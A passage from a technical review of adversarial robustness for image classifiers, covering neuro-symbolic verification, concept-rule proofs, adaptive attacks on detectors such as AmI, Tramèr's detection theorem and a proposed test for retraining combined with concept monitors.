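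*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a network extracts symbols from an input and a probabilistic step reasons with them. It proves that exact verification is NP^#P-hard, so searching for a harmful input would remain hard even if a computer could do all the counting instantly. The paper proposes an approximate method based on relaxation, which replaces difficult calculations with simpler bounds that contain every possible result. If every result within the bounds is safe, the system is safe. Otherwise, the system may still be safe, but the method can't prove it.

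Adding a reasoning step doesn't by itself make a system trustworthy. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) reviews work in which such systems routinely learned shortcuts in reasoning, and notes that claims about their trustworthiness have outpaced thorough testing. Neither accuracy nor a certified bound on the output can reveal such a shortcut.

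### Proving rules about concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, try to prove that a network obeys concept rules. Their rule language, Conspec, compares the strengths of two concepts, so it needs no threshold for deciding whether a concept is present. One rule is that if the network predicts "truck", "wheels" must be stronger than "ears".

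The concept strengths come from CLIP, through a learned linear map like the one Hu and colleagues later used for their concept heatmaps. The classifier is a ResNet18 trained on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the class's training images. Pairing relevant attributes with irrelevant ones gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only the comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images.

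To make the proof manageable, they ignore most of the network. Each image becomes a list of 512 activations just before the final layer, and that layer and the map to CLIP are both linear. A proof then works as follows:

1. Record the lowest and highest value of each activation over a set of images, such as all those that the network classifies as trucks. These 512 ranges define a box.
2. Use a solver to look for any point in the box at which the network predicts "truck" but "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels".
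3. If there is no such point, the rule holds everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample and measures how badly it breaks the rule.

Each check took at most a few seconds, but Mangal and colleagues found that rules held only in small regions. Restricting the box to correctly classified images reduced the violations, and splitting each class into groups with similar activation patterns reduced them further. All the rules held in two of the 11 boxes for trucks and one of the ten for cars, but each of those boxes contained just one point, so proving a rule there is no stronger than testing it on a single image.

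Boxes produce many counterexamples because they ignore how activations vary together. If one image has activations (0, 0) and another has (1, 1), the box also includes (0, 1) and (1, 0), even if no real image produces them. With 512 activations, most of the box may correspond to no meaningful image. A counterexample may therefore reveal a fault in the network, or it may be a combination of activations that never occurs.

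The map from ResNet18's activations to CLIP's format is another weak point. It accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's image representations on test images, so a rule proved through the map may not hold for CLIP's own representation of an image. In one example, CLIP correctly classified an image as a plane, while ResNet18 and the mapped activations both indicated a ship.

Even a perfect proof of "truck implies wheels stronger than ears" wouldn't prevent misclassification, because attacks like those Hu and colleagues tested can change the class and the concepts together. The proof also doesn't specify how much an image can change while the rule still holds. To cover every small change to a photograph, a verifier would have to show that all the resulting activations stay inside the box. This requires tracing regions through the ignored layers, as in the untested half-space search.

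### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEMLP | a minimum average accuracy | a population of clean and attacked images, with no stated limit | the error rates under attack are known, and errors are independent |
| Sensing-Reasoning Pipeline | the answer for one input can't change | every change up to size C | the bounds on the sensors and the reasoning calculation are correct |
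| Conspec | a concept rule holds | every point in a box of activations | the map to CLIP gives meaningful concept strengths |

A bad rule affects each method differently. KEMLP learns its weights from labelled images, so it can give little influence to a rule that often fails. The Sensing-Reasoning Pipeline treats its rule weights as settings, and a wrong rule with a large weight can make a wrong answer provably stable. Conspec would usually find a counterexample to a bad rule, but the developer would still have to work out whether the rule, the network or the map was at fault.

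### A possible guarantee for concept probes

Randomized smoothing works for any model whose output lies between 0 and 1, so a developer could also apply it to concept probes. Suppose the smoothed readings for a stop sign are 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal". For any change to the input up to half of σ, they stay above 0.78 and 0.63, so "red and octagonal" also stays above 0.63 under the minimum t-norm. If an attacker lowers the confidence in "stop sign" below 0.5 with such a change, the truth value of "red and octagonal implies stop sign" also falls below 0.5, and the monitor raises an alarm.

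This argument does not assume independence, and the calculation is easy because the rule's truth value can only fall as a concept reading rises. But the guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.84σ, the point at which the "octagonal" reading could drop to 0.5. With σ = 0.25, the limit is a total change of 0.21, so altering one colour value of one pixel by 0.3 would exceed it. More noise would raise the limit but make the concepts harder to read. The monitor would also have to process many noisy copies of every photograph. Neither Dankworth and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this combination.

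## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Many published defences against adversarial examples have failed once researchers designed attacks to defeat them, and monitors have failed especially often. The concept monitors for images described so far have not been tested this way, but results for similar monitors and some figures from the 2026 retraining experiments suggest that an informed attacker could evade them.

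### Why the attack has to target the defence

An adaptive attack on a monitored network has to lower the alarm score as well as the confidence in the correct class. A high detection rate against ordinary attacks implies little about how well a monitor would detect adaptive ones. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value usually allows it 17 levels, so an attack can try only a tiny fraction of the possible images. A monitor may flag 99% of the harmful images that an ordinary attack produces and still miss a vast number of others, and an adaptive attacker needs to find only one of them.

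### Misleading gradients

An attack can also fail because its gradients are wrong or useless, even though harmful images exist within the limit. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, and it makes a vulnerable network look robust.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks that classify images of ballots. After training, these networks often gave one class a confidence of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, because the true values were so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them. The gradient was then zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. Using a different loss function solved this problem.

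Rounding a concept monitor's readings to 0 or 1 hides its gradients in the same way, but an attacker who knows the monitor can use the gradients of the unrounded readings.

An evaluation can overestimate a defence because of masking, but also because it uses badly chosen attack settings, such as too few steps or the wrong step size, or too narrow a range of attacks (*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025). The step size is one reason to doubt the retraining results of Dankworth and colleagues.

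AutoAttack addresses some of these problems for ordinary classifiers. Its four attacks need no manual tuning, and one uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. But AutoAttack only searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, without checking whether they trigger an alarm, so running it on a classifier with a monitor is not an adaptive test of the monitor.

### The record since 2017

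*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises three studies that shaped how researchers test defences:

- In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attacks could evade ten proposed detection methods.
- In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks got around them.
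- In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences published since 2018.

The researchers chose which defences to attack, so these counts don't give a failure rate for all defences. But they show that acceptance at a good conference is weak evidence that a defence works. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) concludes that the attacker in a test must know how the defence works and be free to change strategy in response.

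Adversarial training is the main exception, since it has kept much of its measured robustness under adaptive attacks. Some newer defences have also stayed fairly robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification, which may remove an attacker's changes. One compression model relied on gradient masking and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Two others, which reconstruct realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy. Against these two, an attack using approximate gradients sometimes beat one using the true gradients at a perturbation limit of 16/255, which suggests that some masking remained.

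### A monitor trained against its own attackers

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested whether adversarial training can make a monitor robust. They kept an ordinary classifier fixed and trained a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a low probability, the monitor rejects the image.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, a seven-step PGD attack searches for images that make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class and make the verifier miss the correct one. The verifier then learns to recover the correct class from these images. Another term in the attack makes the images resemble the wrong class in the classifier's hidden layers.

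The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean images and computed a separate attack against each monitor. The table shows how often images that fooled the classifier also got past the monitor, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
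|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy (a score from all the class outputs) | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from normal activations | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Adversarially trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The first four monitors are almost useless here. Most have an AUC below 0.1, which means that they score attacked images as less suspicious than most clean ones. The linear classifier on activations is the monitor that most resembles a set of concept probes, but it learns to recognise attacks rather than named concepts.

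Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the verifier's advantage. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%. The term that makes training images resemble the wrong class in the hidden layers didn't help detection. Without it, the share of attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the verifier was less accurate on clean images.

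The verifier still misses more than half of the attacks, and the true figure may be higher because the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class for each image. A real attacker could try all nine and keep whichever worked. Three attacks gave nearly the same result, including one that started from AutoAttack's images. But in all three, the part that targeted the verifier used gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out gradient masking.

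The verifier did much worse against an attack that limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. About 95% of these attacks got through on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a weakness against other types of change, but the size of the limit may also matter. They allowed a total change of 3.0. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives only about 1.7, so the attack could make larger total changes than the verifier had trained for. The same calculation gives about 5.2 for a full-size STL-10 image, so the 3.0 limit was tighter than the verifier's training limit on that dataset.

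### The dispute over AmI

The closest precedent for an attack on a concept monitor comes from face recognition. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proposed a monitor called AmI. Its premise is that a network should recognise a face from features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and that the image may be adversarial if the network reaches its answer another way.

AmI looks for the neurons that respond to noses by replacing the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and recording which neurons change most. It then pastes the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change least. Neurons that pass both tests count as nose neurons. AmI runs a second copy of the network in which these feature neurons are stronger and the others weaker, and it raises an alarm if the two copies classify the face as different people.

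Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial images across seven kinds of attack, with false alarms on 9.91% of normal images. An earlier method, feature squeezing, detected 55%, with false alarms on 23.3% of normal images.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% for untargeted attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01. He computed each attack against the original network alone, checked whether AmI raised an alarm, and tried again if it did. This worked for every image, with a median of 25 attempts.

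The two results are closer than they look. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have caught about 97% of individual attempts, close to the 94% in the original paper. But a per-attempt detection rate is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can keep trying, especially one who has a private copy of the monitor and can fail without alerting anyone.

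#### The replies

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objected that Carlini had counted only AmI's misses. They also tested different values of β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the feature neurons. They reproduced his 0% detection rate with β at its default of 60, but when they lowered it to 5, AmI detected all the images that had evaded it.

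The first objection does little to defend AmI's security, because an attacker would also select the images that get through, and Carlini did compare his result with AmI's false-alarm rate. The second shows only that images chosen to evade one version of AmI don't evade another. An adaptive attacker would have repeated the search with β set to 5.

Ma and colleagues also found that AmI's original results depended on choosing β separately for each attack. In the table, the patch attack adds a small patch to the face and the glasses attack adds patterned glasses, each in two versions. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly.

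| Attack | Detection reported for AmI | Detection with β = 60 | β needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't tune the monitor this way, because the defender doesn't know which attack is coming.

Ma and Ye published fuller counts, including false alarms, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). They generated 6,705 images with the attack Carlini used, but their figures for the default setting cover only 4,264.

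| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images the network got wrong | 13 | 1,320 |
| Alarms on these | 10 | 1,320 |
| Images the network got right | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Alarms on these | 10 | 4,948 |

With β at 5, AmI caught every error but also raised an alarm on about 92% of the correct predictions. Ma and Ye emphasise the perfect detection rate and don't discuss what the false alarm rate implies. The altered copy of the network correctly identified the person in only 437 of the 6,705 images, so it disagreed with the original on nearly every image, and AmI did little better than a monitor that flags everything.

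These false-alarm figures come from attacks that failed to fool the network, and the rate on ordinary photographs might be lower. The two columns cover different sets of images, since β affects only the altered copy and can't change how many errors the original network makes. Results also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network. Neither reply includes a value of β that gives few false alarms and withstands an attack computed for that value.

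### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust up to a limit ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2, if computing time doesn't matter. Building a robust monitor is therefore closer in difficulty to building a robust classifier than it seems, even though the monitor only has to detect that something is wrong.

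Here, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on a clean image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects it. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, producing the image z. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, output the class it gives.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and output the class it gives that image.

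The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. If the search finds another image first, that image is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the image is at most ε from x. The detector is robust up to ε, so any image it accepts within that distance of x gets the correct class.

The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The new classifier isn't practical, since no known method can reliably search all the images around z when the detector is a large neural network. But the classifier needs no further training data.

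Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different class. Suppose an attacker alters a clean image by at most ε. The point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier gets it right. If the classifier gets the altered image wrong, the two classes differ and the detector rejects the altered image. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

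#### A check on strong claims

The theorem provides a quick check on a new monitor. If the monitor's claimed results imply a classifier far more robust than any yet built, either its inventors have unknowingly made a breakthrough or they tested it with too weak an attack. Tramèr considers a weak attack more likely, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time does.

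He applied the check to 14 published detectors, estimating each one's robust accuracy by subtracting its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75% for total changes of up to 2.9, but the best classifier reached only 30% at half that limit. For 12 of the 14, the claimed robustness was well above that of the best classifiers. Most had been tested only against attacks that weren't adapted to them.

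One of the 12 was a 2018 detector that measures how far activations are from their normal values. Its paper claimed at least 81% at a limit of 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far later attacked a simplified detector of this kind, and 97% to 100% of their attacks evaded it.

Their own verifier passes the check. On CIFAR-10, it misses 57.2% of attacks and rejects 5.6% of clean images, and the classifier gets 6.6% of clean images wrong. That leaves a robust accuracy of about 31% at 8/255, far below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at 4/255. The heatmap monitor by Hu and colleagues also passes, with about 44% against PGD at 8/255. Passing shows only that the claim is modest enough to be believable, not that the monitor is robust, and the heatmap monitor's figure comes from attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

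The check would be more demanding at 0.3, the limit Dankworth and colleagues used for traffic signs. A monitor that caught nearly every harmful change within that limit would imply a classifier robust at 0.15, or about 38 brightness levels. Gürel and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on 12 kinds of sign. It had been trained for a limit of 8 levels and classified only 13% of images correctly at 32.

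The theorem covers an attack only if change is measured so that the combined size of two small changes is at most the sum of their individual sizes. The usual measure for a sticker or patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property.

### Attacks that make the rules hold

The 2026 preprint by Dankworth and colleagues offers indirect evidence on evading a concept monitor. The reversed ConPAtt, the control in their retraining experiment, raises rule compliance and usually also causes misclassification. A monitor based on the same rules would be less likely to flag the altered images, so this attack resembles an attempt to evade the monitor.

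The table gives the results for traffic signs before retraining. The last two columns are rough bounds on how often a monitor would raise an alarm if breaking any of the eight rules triggered one. For example, a compliance of 0.993 means that images break 0.056 rules on average, so at most 5.6% of images can break any.

| Network | Misclassified under attack | Compliance, clean | Compliance, attacked | Alarms, clean | Alarms, attacked |
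|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 86.5% | 0.937 | 0.982 | at least 6.3% | at most 14.4% |
| M3 | 91.3% | 0.938 | 0.993 | at least 6.2% | at most 5.6% |
| ResNet-8 | 100% | 0.941 | 0.998 | at least 5.9% | at most 1.6% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.910 | 1.000 | at least 9.0% | at most 0.4% |
| ViT | 100% | 0.827 | 0.997 | at least 17.3% | at most 2.4% |

For four of the five networks, the monitor would raise fewer alarms on the attacked images than on clean ones, although the network misclassified nearly all of the attacked images. Even for LeNet-5, at least 72% of the attacked images would be misclassified without an alarm. Dankworth and colleagues didn't test a monitor or draw these conclusions themselves.

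The conclusion depends heavily on the experiment's conditions. The limit of 0.3 is very large, and the same attack might fail at 8/255. The attacker can also easily satisfy the rules, because 35 of the 43 classes have none. If every class had rules, the attacker would have to create the readings that belong to the wrong class, which is probably harder.

The results for handwritten digits suggest that fuller rules help. The digit rules cover all ten classes, and the same attack raised compliance above its clean level only for LeNet-5. Compliance fell for the other four networks. For ResNet-8, which misclassified 89.3% of the attacked images, it fell from 0.987 to 0.946. On average, an attacked image then broke about 1.1 of the 21 rules, compared with 0.3 for a clean image, so a monitor would have had something to detect. But this attack tried to satisfy all the rules at once and did not target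 a particular wrong class. An attacker who targeted whichever class was easiest to make consistent with the rules might do better.

### Combining retraining with a monitor

Retraining and monitoring could complement each other, because retraining makes it harder to change the predicted class and the monitor might catch some of the attacks that still succeed. If rejecting an image counts as safe, adding a monitor can't help the attacker, because any image that fools the network without raising an alarm would also fool the network alone. However, the monitor may provide no extra protection and only raise false alarms.

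It is tempting to estimate the benefit by multiplying. Suppose attacks fool a retrained network on 20% of images, and a monitor misses 30% of attacks in a separate test. Multiplying gives 6%. But the correct calculation is

share of wrong answers accepted = share of images that fool the network × share of those that raise no alarm

The second factor has to be measured on attacks that fool this retrained network while trying to avoid this monitor. The 30% comes from different attacks, probably on a different network. If every image that can fool the network can also be altered to fool it without raising an alarm, the true result is 20%, and the monitor has no effect.

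The figure is likely to be well above 6%. Attacks that beat a retrained network may have to make the sign look more like another class, which may also change the concept readings to match. The probes also use the same activations as the classifier, so their failures aren't independent. In tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, a single search usually both changed the class and evaded a simple monitor. Their verifier did better, but they combined it with an ordinary classifier, so how well it works with an adversarially trained one is unknown.

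Retraining can also damage the monitor, as the loss of VGG-16's symbol readings shows. If the probes detected nothing, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the network correctly recognised a stop sign. But if an attacker made the network classify the sign as one of the 35 classes without rules, every rule would hold and the monitor would accept the wrong answer.

Dankworth and colleagues also measured compliance on the compliance-raising images after PGD retraining. It was still higher than on clean images for all five traffic-sign networks, for example 0.942 against 0.900 for LeNet-5 and 0.885 against 0.825 for ViT. They don't report how often the retrained networks misclassified these images, so the results don't show a successful attack on the combination of retraining and monitoring. But they do suggest that retraining wouldn't make such images stand out.

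### A test that would count

A convincing test would measure how often an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted by the complete system. It could work as follows:

1. **Fix the system.** Retrain the network, refit the probes, and write rules for every class. Choose one alarm threshold on clean photographs, for example to flag 5% of correct predictions, and keep it for every attack.
2. **Attack the whole system.** Compute new images against the retrained network and its monitor together, with the goal of a wrong class and no alarm. Allow many starting points and any wrong class, and count an image as lost if any attempt succeeds.
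3. **Check that the attack works.** Use more steps, and include an attack without gradients. Raise the limit too. A larger limit includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a lower success rate at a larger limit means that the attack is failing.
4. **Compare four systems.** Test the original network and the retrained one, each with and without the monitor, and give the attacker the same computing time for each. Repeat the comparison for networks retrained on PGD examples and on rule-breaking ones.
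5. **Replace the concepts.** Train a monitor without named concepts on the same activations, and set it to the same false-alarm rate.

The test should include a small per-pixel limit such as 8/255 as well as 0.3, and at least one attack that limits the total change instead. The main results would be the attacker's success rate, the false-alarm rate and the clean accuracy. If the attacker succeeds as often against the retrained network with the monitor as without it, the monitor offers no protection against an informed attacker, however many ordinary PGD images it detects.
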